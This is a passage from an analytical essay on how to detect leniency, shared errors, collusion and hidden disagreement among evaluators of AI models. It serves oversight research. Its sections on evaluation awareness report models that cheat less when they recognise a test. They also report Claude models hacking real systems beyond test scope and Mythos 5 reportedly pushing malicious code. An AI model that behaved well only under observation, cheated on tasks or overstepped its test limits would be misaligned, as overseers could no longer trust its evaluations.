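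A test for harshness towards DeepSeek in particular would compare CAISI's scores with developers' own scores for American models too. If OpenAI's published scores exceeded CAISI's by as much as DeepSeek's do, CAISI would be strict with developers in general. CAISI may be strict in this way, since it notes that its scores on the standard programming benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, software and token budgets. Subtracting the gap for American models from the gap for DeepSeek would remove the effect of that general strictness.

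The dispute is also about capability, which complicates any conclusion about leniency. A developer wants a model to look capable when advertising it, but weak when arguing that it isn't dangerous. DeepSeek's higher figures are the less reassuring ones about safety, so they can't show that it was lenient in the sense used here. Likewise, if national rivalry did lead CAISI to underrate a Chinese model's abilities, CAISI would also have underrated the danger from them.

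A second government institute might help if it worked separately. In July, the UK and US institutes tested the hacking ability of Kimi K3, another Chinese model. It scored 32.2%, while leading American models averaged 76.2% (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*). The two institutes produced a joint result, so nobody can compare their verdicts. Even separate results might not reveal a bias that two allied governments share.

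### Whether AI data could support the test

Existing AI data can't yet support the client comparison. METR's public list has 15 model evaluation reports, each marked as a partnership or as having no company involvement. All 12 partnerships concern models from OpenAI or Anthropic, and the other three reports concern models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. If METR were more favourable to its partners, nobody could tell whether the cause was the partnership, the developer's nationality or the models themselves. The comparison would also need a second evaluator's answers to the same safety questions about both groups, and these don't seem to exist.

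The small number of leading developers also makes bias harder to detect. Only six companies have agreed to hire auditors under the White House accord, and the worked example needed twelve developers to detect a fairly large bias. Adding more models won't fully solve this problem, but having evaluators grade many individual transcripts would reduce the chance error for each developer.

A before-and-after study like the one of S&P could work with fewer companies. If a developer hires an organisation that has already published verdicts on it, researchers could check whether those verdicts become more favourable relative to those of another evaluator whose relationship with the developer hasn't changed. Researchers could use changes in access in the same way. For example, METR reviewed Anthropic under different terms in October and November, but the reviews covered different risks and used very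 different amounts of evidence, so researchers would learn little about the effect of the terms by comparing them.

Better disclosure would help most. The Indian study was possible only because a regulator made agencies reveal their income from each client. AI evaluators could publish what each developer gives them in fees, free computing and access, and whether the developer can edit or veto their reports. It would also help to assess some developers in which the evaluator has no particular stake. For CAISI, these might be companies from a country that is neither an ally nor a rival. If the gap between CAISI's results and another evaluator's were the same for American models as for this neutral group, but wider for Chinese ones, that would suggest harshness towards China rather than favour towards American companies.

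Evaluators could also test themselves with less effort by giving two groups of graders the same transcripts of a model's behaviour. One group would be told that the model came from a partner, and the other that it came from a developer the evaluator doesn't work with. Any consistent difference in the grades must come from the label, because the behaviour is identical. This test would miss favouritism in the choice of tests or the wording of the final report, and it would fail if graders recognised the model from its style.

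## Checking for errors that all evaluators share

All the methods so far depend on disagreement. If two evaluators make the same mistake about a claim, they agree on it, and these methods don't detect it. A *shared error* is a mistake that several evaluators make because they use the same methods, data, tools or assumptions. Shared errors can hide leniency and can make the most accurate evaluator look like the least accurate.

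### How shared error can reverse the result

Suppose three evaluators judge the evidence for the same claims. Evaluators 1 and 2 use the same flawed test and are wrong on the same 20% of claims. Evaluator 3 uses a different test and is wrong on 10%, independently of the other two.

Evaluators 1 and 2 agree on every claim. Evaluators 1 and 3 agree when both are right (0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72) and when both are wrong (0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02), which makes 74% of claims. Evaluators 2 and 3 also agree on 74%. With these rates, the agreement equations used earlier, which assume independent errors, become:

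- (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₂) = 1.00
- (1 − 2e₁)(1 − 2e₃) = 0.48
- (1 − 2e₂)(1 − 2e₃) = 0.48

Solving these as before gives evaluators 1 and 2 an estimated error rate of zero and evaluator 3 a rate of 26%. The other two's mistakes are attributed to evaluator 3, who is actually the best of the three. If evaluators 1 and 2 made all those mistakes by passing inadequate claims, they would be lenient, but evaluator 3 would look harsh for rejecting those claims. A majority vote wouldn't help, because evaluators 1 and 2 would always outvote evaluator 3.

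Most evaluators' errors don't overlap so completely, but a much smaller overlap can cause the same problem. In the next table, evaluators 1 and 2 are still each wrong on 20% of claims and evaluator 3 on 10%. Only the share of claims that 1 and 2 both get wrong changes.

| Claims that 1 and 2 both get wrong | Estimated error rate of 1 and 2 | Estimated error rate of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 4% (independent errors) | 20% | 10% |
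| 7% | 15% | 15% |
| 15% | 5% | 23% |
| 20% (identical errors) | 0% | 26% |

Evaluator 3 looks worst once the overlap between the errors of evaluators 1 and 2 passes 7%, compared with the 4% expected by chance. An overlap of 7% corresponds to a correlation of only about 0.19 between their errors. Every estimate in the table is a possible error rate, so the user would see no sign of a problem.

### How many independent evaluators a panel is worth

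Averaging several evaluators' estimates helps because one evaluator's overestimate tends to cancel another's underestimate. Correlated errors tend to go the same way, so less of the error cancels. If n evaluators make errors of similar size, and the correlation between any two evaluators' errors is r, their average is only as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

evaluators with independent errors. Five evaluators with r = 0.6 are worth 5 / 3.4, or about 1.5. Adding more of the same kind hardly helps, since a hundred of them would be worth about 1.7. Two evaluators with fully independent errors would be worth more than that.

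Even this formula gives too optimistic an estimate if all the evaluators share the same bias, because r doesn't measure that bias and averaging doesn't remove it.

The agreement rate alone isn't enough to determine r, because accurate evaluators agree often even when they share no errors. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, note that two models with 90% accuracy and independent errors would agree on at least 81% of questions by chance. They therefore measure how far agreement exceeds the level expected from the two models' accuracies. This works for exam questions, but evaluators' accuracy on safety verdicts is usually unknown.

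Evaluators who work separately may not make independent errors. Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986). Engineers had hoped to make critical systems safer by having several teams write the same program and taking a vote among the outputs. Working from one specification, students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decided whether to launch an interceptor at an incoming missile. Knight and Leveson then ran every version on a million inputs.

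The programs were individually very reliable. But 1,255 of the inputs made more than one program fail, about ten times as many as would be expected if the programs had failed independently. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and different people made mistakes in the same places. For example, several programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can fail when a computer rounds its numbers. AI evaluators have more reasons to share errors than those students did, because they often share tests, tools and evidence too.

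### Shared tests and evidence

In 2025, government bodies from eight countries and the European Commission ran a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out tasks. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the tasks on fraud and leaks of sensitive information came from public benchmarks, and that Singapore ran the main tests with a single tool. A badly written task in one of those benchmarks would have affected every participant's results.

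The exercise's hacking tests had a fault of this kind. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the results, reports that the two models ran into bugs in the simulated computers on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. The models could still have solved these tasks in other ways, but the bugs may have lowered their scores. Any evaluator who reran the tasks on the same simulated computers would run into the same bugs and get a similarly low score, which would be reassuring because it suggests that the models are poor at hacking.

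A test supplier's mistake can also affect several tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real companies' systems during hacking tests, all built by the same outside partner. Claude was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the internet.

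Anthropic's first search for such incidents covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed one of the four. Staff came across the missed transcripts while collecting material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked most relevant. This search found the four known incidents again and no other case as serious. Finding the known incidents is some evidence that the search worked, but a Claude reviewer might still overlook the same things as the Claude model it is reviewing.

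Common tools also have advantages. AISI has released its testing toolkit, Inspect, and parts of the software behind its own evaluations. When many people use the same code, they are likely to find more of its bugs. Shared settings also make it easier to tell leniency from a difference in method, but evaluators who all use the same settings can't tell from their agreement whether those settings are misleading. Evaluators should therefore match their methods to explain a disagreement and change them to test an agreement.

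The developer's choice of evidence can mislead every reviewer, even if they use different methods. If a second reviewer worked from the same company data as METR, it would independently assess Anthropic's reasoning, but any gaps in the data would affect both reviews.

Developers also influence who assesses their models. Jones (2026) reported in *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* that Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 without submitting it to the UK institute, the first time it had done so. If the missing evaluator uses different methods from the others, agreement among the rest becomes less informative, whatever the developer's reason for leaving it out.

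### LLM judges that make the same mistakes

Evaluators often use LLM judges to grade transcripts, and may pick judges from different companies in the hope that their errors will differ. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models make the same errors. On one public leaderboard, 71 models had answered about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen at random. On a second leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

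Models from the same company made mistakes that were more alike, but using models from different companies only partly solves the problem of shared errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even when their companies and designs differed. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated link between them.

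They also had 20 models rate how well job applicants' CVs matched job descriptions, and compared the ratings with human ones. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, the correlation between their errors was about 0.65. At that level, all 20 models together would be worth about 1.5 independent raters. The true number of independent raters may be somewhat higher, because an odd human rating makes all the models look wrong in the same direction.

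A judge without an answer key tends to mark an answer right if it would have given the same answer itself, so mistakes it shares with the model it is grading get marked right too. Judges in the study consistently overrated models that were less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges on 39 models and found that the judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for the models' accuracy. They also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models improved, so a panel of today's strongest judges may be less varied than the panels in these studies.

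For safety, agreement between LLM judges and people matters more. In the 2025 joint exercise, two LLM judges and human graders assessed whether agents had behaved safely. One judge differed from the humans in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%. The rate varied by language, from 15% to 36% for the first judge and 23% to 41% for the second.

In most languages, both judges were more lenient than the human graders. One task asked the agent to move money from stolen accounts into a personal one, and the judges considered this harmless. In other tasks, the agent started to carry out a harmful request and then stopped to ask a question. The human graders failed the agent for starting, but some judges passed it because it hadn't finished.

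Two judges that lean the same way may still err on different tasks, so comparing them might have exposed some of these mistakes, but not the overall lean. Subtracting a fixed amount for leniency wouldn't work either, because both judges were stricter than the human graders in Mandarin Chinese. The human grades were also imperfect, since annotators sometimes disagreed about the same behaviour.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) deleted the second half of the user's last message from medical conversations and had four models reply. A safe reply would point out that information was missing or ask for it. Four LLM judges, from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google, graded the replies. Afrasyab, a physician, and two independent clinicians also graded 50 of them without seeing the judges' verdicts.

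The judges accepted between 66% and 84% of the 50 replies. The stricter of the two independent clinicians accepted 52% and the other accepted 70%. Pooling the judges made the results more stable, in that the ranking of the four models stayed the same whichever judge Afrasyab left out. But it didn't bring the verdicts closer to the clinicians':

| Rule for accepting a reply | Accepted, but rejected by the stricter clinician | Agreement with that clinician beyond chance (kappa) |
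|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's judge accepts | 17 | 0.26 |
| xAI's judge accepts | 9 | 0.55 |
| At least two of the four accept | 16 | 0.30 |
| All four accept | 8 | 0.56 |

Kappa is 0 for agreement no better than chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Requiring all four judges to accept a reply, rather than only two, halved the number of apparent false passes. That rule seems sensible where a false pass is more dangerous than a false failure, but the sample is too small to establish it. The two clinicians also disagreed on 26% of the replies, so the stricter clinician may sometimes have been wrong.

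The judges also agreed most where they seemed least reliable. On replies to questions that actually lacked essential information, they were unanimous 88% of the time, and their acceptance rate was 27 points above the human majority's. On replies to questions that were still answerable, they were unanimous 65% of the time, and their acceptance rate was 14 points above the majority's. These subgroups are small, and Afrasyab both sorted the questions and was one of the three people whose votes determined the human majority.

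### Models that recognise a test

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's recognition that someone is testing it. A model that behaves better when it recognises a test can behave equally well for every evaluator. The evaluators could then all be wrong in the same direction, even if they use different tasks, software and graders.

Recent models very often consider whether they are being evaluated. In one of UK AISI's pre-release tests, Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 96% of runs, according to a report by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This doesn't mean that the model behaved differently as a result. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) warns that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening.

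A small experiment suggests that recognising a test can greatly change a model's behaviour. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. With the line, the share of runs in which Fable 5.2 cheated fell from 34% to 7%. For the slightly older Fable 5.1, it fell only from 57% to 53%. If ten evaluators had each run a version that Fable 5.2 recognised as a test of its behaviour, they might all have got about 7% and found their agreement reassuring. The result is tentative because it comes from one task and a few days' work.

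Evaluation awareness can also make models look worse. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models' choices in OpenAI's safety tests with their choices in comparable real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model only that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for had a large effect. A true description shifted the results in the opposite direction from a false one. This may explain the drop in Fable 5.2's cheating, because the added line identified the task as a benchmark and described what it measured.

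Evaluators therefore need to measure the effect for each model, but they don't always do so. In Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2, an automated judge found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, up from 32% for Claude Opus 5. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how awareness had changed the model's behaviour, or even in which direction.

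Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the intended scope in nine of 43 runs of AISI's hacking tests, affecting real people and organisations. Both evaluators found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive of the models they tested. However, XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagreed about whether newer models had behaved better because their training had improved or because they recognised the tests. More tests that the models can recognise would be unlikely to settle this, however many evaluators ran them.

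### How a road test exposed Volkswagen

The Volkswagen emissions scandal is a well-known case of a product that behaved differently during a test. US regulators measured diesel cars' emissions in a laboratory, running each car on rollers through a set driving pattern. Volkswagen's software used clues such as the position of the steering wheel to recognise the test, and turned on the full emissions controls only during it. Many laboratories could have run the standard test and all wrongly agreed that the cars were clean.

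Thompson, Carder and colleagues, of West Virginia University, used a different method in *In-Use Emissions Testing of Light-Duty Diesel Vehicles in the United States* (2014). They fitted portable instruments to three diesel cars and drove them on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Passat 5 to 20 times. Both had met the limit in the laboratory. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so it was possible to pass the road test.

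The road test did not reveal the cause of the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical problems for more than a year before it admitted in September 2015 that it had installed software to defeat the tests. Likewise, when two ways of testing an AI model give different results, one of them is misleading, but finding the cause takes further work. The cause may also be unintentional, unlike Volkswagen's, because a model can learn on its own to treat tests differently.

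For AI models, the nearest thing to a road test is real use. OpenAI has started to track the gap between its safety tests and real use. Its *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring during training and deployment, and audits that try to provoke bad behaviour. These methods are varied enough to catch errors that any one of them would miss, but a single company still runs and interprets them all. Real use is also a poor guide to the rarest and worst risks, since very few users ask for help with a biological weapon.

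### Comparing agreement within and across methods

Evaluators can look for shared errors by using two methods to answer the same question. If evaluators agree because the evidence is clear, those using different methods should agree about as much as those using the same method.

In the example at the start of this section, evaluators 1 and 2 used the same flawed test. Suppose evaluator 4 joins them, uses the same method as evaluator 3, and is also wrong on an independent 10% of claims. The agreement rates are then:

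| Evaluators compared | Agreement (a) | 2a − 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2, same method | 100% | 1.00 |
| 3 and 4, same method | 82% | 0.64 |
| Any pair with different methods | 74% | 0.48 |

Agreement across methods is lower than agreement within either method, but that alone doesn't prove that any evaluators share errors, since less accurate evaluators also agree less. If errors were independent, 2a − 1 for any pair would equal the product of the two evaluators' values of 1 − 2e. Multiplying the figures for the two same-method pairs would then give the same result as multiplying those for two different-method pairs, such as 1 with 3 and 2 with 4, because each calculation includes all four evaluators once. The results are instead 1.00 × 0.64 = 0.64 and 0.48 × 0.48 = 0.23, so some of the evaluators must share errors.

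In *Independence Tests Without Ground Truth for Noisy Learners*, Corrada-Emmanuel, Pantridge and colleagues (2020) propose a more general check that allows for different rates of false passes and false failures. It estimates the error rates separately from each set of three evaluators and compares the results. In the simple version used here, evaluator 3's estimated error rate is 26% when grouped with evaluators 1 and 2, but 10% when grouped with evaluator 4 and either 1 or 2. The researchers conjecture, but have not proved, that the errors are independent if all four sets give consistent results.

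They also devised a test for correlated errors among three evaluators. The share of adequate claims in a sample must be a fraction of whole numbers, such as 37 out of 100. If the errors are correlated, the formula for independent errors will almost always give a share that no such fraction can equal. In practice this test is too sensitive, because real evaluators nearly always share a few errors. Their work leaves open the more useful question of how large a mismatch has to be before it matters.

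None of these calculations can show which evaluators share the errors. The verdicts in the example would be the same if evaluators 1 and 2 were never wrong, and 3 and 4 were each wrong on 26% of claims, including 17% on which both were wrong. Knowing how the evaluators worked helps to decide between these explanations. If 1 and 2 ran the same software while 3 and 4 graded by hand without conferring, it is more likely that 1 and 2 share the errors. Evaluators who coordinated their verdicts could also produce this pattern, and coordination needs different remedies from shared errors.

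The best method to change depends on the suspected source of the error:

| Suspected source | What to change |
|---|---|
| Public benchmark tasks | Write new tasks that test the same ability |
| Testing software | Rerun a sample with different software |
| LLM judges | Have people grade a random sample of transcripts |
| The developer's evidence | Let the evaluator choose which records to inspect |
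| Evaluation awareness | Compare with real use, and vary what the model believes the test is for |

Changing one thing at a time makes it easier to find what caused a difference in results. The new method also has to be reliable, because a weak test that misses dangerous abilities will give different results from a strong one even when the strong one has no fault.

The human sample should include cases on which all the judges agree, because that is where their shared errors are. Sending people only the split decisions would save money but miss those errors. In Afrasyab's study, the judges split on 13 of the 50 replies and unanimously accepted eight others that the stricter clinician would have rejected. Those eight would have passed if the clinician had reviewed only the 13 split decisions.

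## Checking for collusion and suppressed disagreement

Evaluators can also agree for reasons unrelated to how they tested the model. They may have coordinated their verdicts (*collusion*), or disagreed in private and left the disagreement out of their published reports. Changing the test method helps against shared errors but not against these problems, because evaluators who have decided to pass a model can do so whatever tests they run.

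### How verdicts come to match

In open collusion, evaluators agree on a verdict or on a rule for reaching one. For example, two auditing firms that depend on the same few developers could promise never to fail a model that the other has passed. They could also reach the same result without talking, through tacit convergence. If each firm noticed that developers stopped hiring auditors whose verdicts stood out, each might soften its own verdicts until they matched.

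An evaluator may also copy a more respected one in good faith. Suppose half of all claims are adequate, evaluator A judges 90% of them correctly and evaluator B judges 70% correctly, with independent errors. When B's own tests point one way and A's published verdict points the other, A is right 79% of the time, so B will make fewer mistakes by deferring to A. But B's verdict then repeats A's, including any leniency, and two favourable verdicts are no more evidence than A's alone.

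If one evaluator is copying another, how often they agree should depend on who publishes first. If evaluators A and B agree on 95% of claims when A publishes first, but on only 80% when B does, B is probably copying A. B may instead be learning from evidence that A published, so it helps to check whether B cites that evidence.

Sometimes evaluators disagree and readers never find out. A developer may block a report or redact the critical parts, or the evaluator may leave out a criticism to protect its access. Suppose an evaluator reviews 20 reports and disagrees with eight of them, and the developers block four of those eight reviews. The public sees 16 reviews, four of them critical, so the rate of disagreement appears to be 25% when it is 40%. With a public list of every review the evaluator had started, readers would see that four were missing and could work out that the true rate was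 between 20% and 40%.

### Why rewarding agreement invites collusion

Someone who can't check verdicts against outcomes might reward evaluators for agreeing, because honest, careful evaluators usually agree. Suppose two evaluators each earn 1 if their verdicts on a model match and nothing otherwise. The model has a serious flaw in 20% of cases. Searching costs an evaluator 0.1 and finds the flaw, if there is one, 80% of the time, with no false alarms.

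If both evaluators search and report honestly, they always match on a sound model. On a flawed one, both find the flaw 64% of the time and both miss it 4%, so they match in 68% of cases. They therefore match with probability 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.68 = 0.936, and each earns 0.836 after a deduction of 0.1 for searching. Two evaluators who always pass the model without searching earn 1 each.

The evaluators don't even need to make a deal. The table shows what A earns, depending on what each of them does:

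| | B searches honestly | B always passes |
|---|---|---|
| **A searches honestly** | 0.836 | 0.74 |
| **A always passes** | 0.84 | 1 |

Evaluator A earns slightly more by passing every model, even if evaluator B is honest, because B passes 84% of models anyway. B has the same incentive, so both have a reason to stop searching without discussing it. If searching were cheaper, neither would gain by abandoning honesty alone, but both would still earn more if they both passed every model.

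### Peer prediction

Economists have looked for payment rules that avoid this problem. In peer prediction, the organiser uses each person's report to predict another person's, and pays according to how accurate the prediction was. *Eliciting Informative Feedback* (Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser, 2005) introduced the method and proved that honest reporting can be a strict equilibrium, which means that anyone who expects the others to be honest earns the most, on average, by being honest too. The payments can also be made large enough to cover the cost of careful work. The organiser must know how likely each finding is and how one person's findings relate to another's.

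In the example, an evaluator who finds a flaw should expect the other to report it 80% of the time, while one who finds nothing should expect the other to report a flaw only about 3.8% of the time. The organiser therefore treats each evaluator's report as a forecast of the chance that the other will report a flaw, 80% for a flaw and 3.8% for a pass. The payment could be 2 × (1 − error²), where the error is the gap between this forecast and the other evaluator's report, counted as 1 for a flaw and 0 for a pass.

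If its partner is honest, an evaluator now earns about 1.79 after costs by searching and reporting honestly, and about 1.70 by always passing, so honesty has become the better choice. But if both evaluators always pass, their forecasts of 3.8% are nearly perfect, and each earns almost 2. Neither gains by starting to search, so this is also an equilibrium, and both evaluators earn more in it than in the honest one.

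Kong and Schoenebeck (2016), in *Equilibrium Selection in Information Elicitation without Verification via Information Monotonicity*, describe coordinated dishonest reporting as one of the two main obstacles to using peer prediction in practice. The other is how much the organiser has to know. They proved that, for a large class of payment rules, honesty can't always pay strictly more than schemes in which everyone swaps the labels, for example by calling every dangerous model safe and every safe one dangerous. They consider such schemes unnatural and risky because of the extreme coordination required.

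Kong and Schoenebeck also designed a rule that pays more for honesty than for most other forms of coordination. Everyone reports a finding and forecasts what the others will report. The rule pays individuals for agreeing, but pays the group for disagreeing. Colluders know each other's plans, so each has an incentive to agree more closely, which lowers the whole group's pay. If everyone follows the same strategy, honest reporting pays at least as much as any other equilibrium. But when people follow different strategies, this guarantee depends on having many participants, and few organisations evaluate leading AI models.

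*Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency* (Dasgupta and Ghosh, 2013) takes another approach, comparing agreement on the same task with agreement across different tasks. A simple version for safety verdicts would pay two evaluators based on how often their verdicts match on the same model, minus how often one's verdict on one model matches the other's verdict on a different model. Evaluators who pass every model always match in both comparisons, so they earn nothing. Honest evaluators match 93.6% of the time on the same model and 73.1% across different models, so each earns about 0.205, or 0.105 after subtracting the cost of the search.

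Evaluators could still exploit this rule by agreeing on something irrelevant. Suppose half the models came from well-known developers, and both evaluators passed those models and failed the rest. Their verdicts would always match on the same model and would match half the time across different models, so each evaluator would earn 0.5 without testing anything. They might settle on this approach without communicating, because both can see who built each model.

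Peer prediction has also had discouraging results in experiments. In *Trick or Treat* (2014), Gao, Mao and colleagues ran a repeated online game in which peer prediction determined players' pay. Players learned to coordinate on uninformative reports. Without peer prediction, most players reported honestly. This doesn't show that a flat fee would work for safety evaluators, because honest reporting took the players no extra effort. A thorough search for flaws takes money and time, and a flat fee gives an evaluator no reason to spend either.

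Continued access can give outside AI evaluators an incentive to agree, much as payment can, even when they are unpaid. Transluce, for example, isn't accepting money from OpenAI for its pilot.

### Tests for too little disagreement

Honest evaluators make mistakes, and independent mistakes produce disagreement. If two evaluators each have an independent 10% error rate, they should differ on 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 18% of claims. The probability that they agree on all of 50 claims is 0.82⁵⁰, or about 1 in 20,000. Even full agreement on 16 claims would be somewhat surprising, with a probability of about 4%.

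The result depends heavily on the assumed error rate. Two evaluators with a 2% error rate should differ on only about 4% of claims, and would agree on all 50 about 14% of the time. Perfect agreement could therefore mean that the evaluators are very good or that the claims were easy. Nobody knows the error rates of real evaluators on safety verdicts, so the test needs an outside benchmark.

An evaluator could provide a baseline for disagreement by having two of its own teams judge the same claims separately. Teams within one organisation share methods and training, so they should normally agree more often than two organisations do. Suppose evaluator A's teams differ on 12% of claims and evaluator B's teams on 10%, but A and B never differ in their published verdicts. Then something is making their published verdicts match.

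Unusually high agreement between two evaluators may come from a private deal or from a shared error, such as a flawed tool that always gives the same result. To tell these apart, investigators need to know which claims the evaluators agree on. Agreement from a shared tool should extend to every claim tested with that tool, including trivial ones. Colluders would have more reason to coordinate on claims that a developer cares about. Agreement that is unusually high only on those claims would therefore be more suspicious, although it could also arise because evaluators work more carefully when the stakes are high. Requiring evaluators to seal their verdicts before seeing each other's would prevent copying, but not a deal they had already made.

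### What happened with LIBOR

A famous example of such a test involves LIBOR, a benchmark for what banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders around the world used it to set interest rates on loans. For the dollar rate, 16 large banks each estimated their own borrowing cost every day. The organisers dropped the four highest and four lowest figures and averaged the rest. They also published each bank's figure, so every bank could see whether its own stood out.

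In 2008, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that several banks seemed to be understating their borrowing costs. Abrantes-Metz, Kraten and colleagues investigated this in *Libor Manipulation?* (2012) by comparing LIBOR with other short-term interest rates, and individual banks' figures with the price of insurance against those banks defaulting. They also examined how much the banks' figures differed from one another. The figures were almost identical in early 2007 and spread out only when the financial crisis began that August.

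Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found some anomalies in the individual figures, but concluded that the evidence was inconsistent with effective manipulation of the overall level of LIBOR. In June 2012, Barclays admitted submitting false figures and agreed to pay US and British authorities about $450 million. Several other banks later settled.

This doesn't entirely contradict the statistical finding. Traders at Barclays had asked for small changes that would help their own positions, and such changes can be dishonest without moving an average very far. But a reader who concluded from the study that the banks had done nothing wrong would have been badly mistaken. The near-identical figures of early 2007 also had an innocent explanation, since large banks could borrow at about the same rate before the crisis. Investigators proved the wrongdoing mainly with emails and chat messages, so a statistical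 test is probably most useful for deciding whose messages to read.

LIBOR also shows how evaluators can converge without colluding. During the crisis, managers at Barclays had the bank's figures lowered because they feared that a high figure would make it look weaker than other banks. They needed no agreement with those banks because they could see the other figures every day. An AI evaluator that fears looking extreme could move its verdict towards those already published.

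### What happened in figure skating

At the 2002 Winter Olympics, a French figure-skating judge said that her federation had pressed her to vote for the Russian pair, though she later took this back. Officials later gave the Canadian pair gold medals too.

Zitzewitz looked for this kind of vote trading in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making* (2006). In both figure skating and ski jumping, judges gave athletes from their own countries higher marks than the other judges gave for the same performance. Because this shows favouritism but not collusion, Zitzewitz also studied how the rest of the panel marked an athlete when one judge came from the athlete's country. In ski jumping, the other judges tended to compensate with lower marks, while in figure skating they appeared to trade votes and judge in blocs.

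This test looks for agreement where one judge has a stake that the others have no obvious reason to share. It doesn't require an estimate of how much honest judges should differ overall. The same approach could work for AI evaluators. If a second evaluator became more favourable towards a developer's models whenever the first had a stake in that developer, the two might be trading favours. The second evaluator might also be copying the first, so researchers would need to know whether it had already seen the first evaluator's verdict.

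The skating authorities responded to the scandals partly by hiding which judge had given which mark. They hoped judges would stop making deals if they couldn't check that the others had kept them. But anonymity also kept outsiders from checking the judges. Zitzewitz found in *Does Transparency Reduce Favoritism and Corruption?* (2014) that skaters' advantage from having a judge from their own country rose slightly after the reforms. That advantage reflects both personal favouritism and vote trading, and the authorities changed other rules at the same time, so the rise doesn't isolate the effect of anonymity. Still, it suggests that hiding who gave which mark is a poor defence against collusion.

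### What outside assessors can publish

Developers' agreements with assessors determine how much disagreement the public can see. These terms seem to have loosened during 2026. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to review and approve METR's post. In October, Anthropic gave up any veto over METR's findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

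OpenAI's November pilot has different terms for different assessors. Zvi Mowshowitz's post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) gives the terms for Apollo Research. Transluce has editorial control over its report, subject to the limits in the table.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redactions | Anthropic can require them in predefined categories, and decides what falls within those | OpenAI can request them for confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can request them for intellectual property and other non-public information |
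| What the assessor can say about redactions | Whether Anthropic made any, and whether findings depended significantly on the missing material | How they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to judge them | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |
| Other terms | Anthropic cannot veto findings | Information from staff needs OpenAI's formal confirmation or independent proof | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

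The first row matters most for hiding disagreement because Anthropic decides what falls within the categories. It therefore settles any dispute over whether something is confidential, even though it may want that material removed. The ban on redacting a finding just because it is unfavourable is a useful safeguard for Apollo, but OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence that supports such a finding.

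The rule about staff conversations could favor OpenAI. Suppose one employee tells Apollo that a safety check was thorough and another says it was rushed. OpenAI has more reason to confirm the first statement. If it declines to confirm the second, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would at least know that something was missing.

NPR reported that Apollo also has to involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee who contacts it but is not on a pre-approved list. An employee who thinks a favourable verdict is wrong may hesitate to speak on those terms. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, criticised the assessors' lack of access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, and that it expects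 to deepen the arrangements over time.

Transluce's agreement prevents it from publishing results, good or bad, on models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public record would omit any disagreement about those models. The safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete findings and could compare them with the public version. Transluce will also report which requests for more access OpenAI declined and how those refusals affected its conclusions.

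Goodfire, another of OpenAI's assessors, will study the internal workings of models mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although it also plans to publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. If Goodfire publishes no criticism, that doesn't amount to a favourable verdict.

### Disagreement that outsiders can't check

METR's November assessment of Anthropic shows how a disagreement can be published without most of the evidence behind it. Anthropic described its redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, and said some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what Anthropic had asked it to remove.

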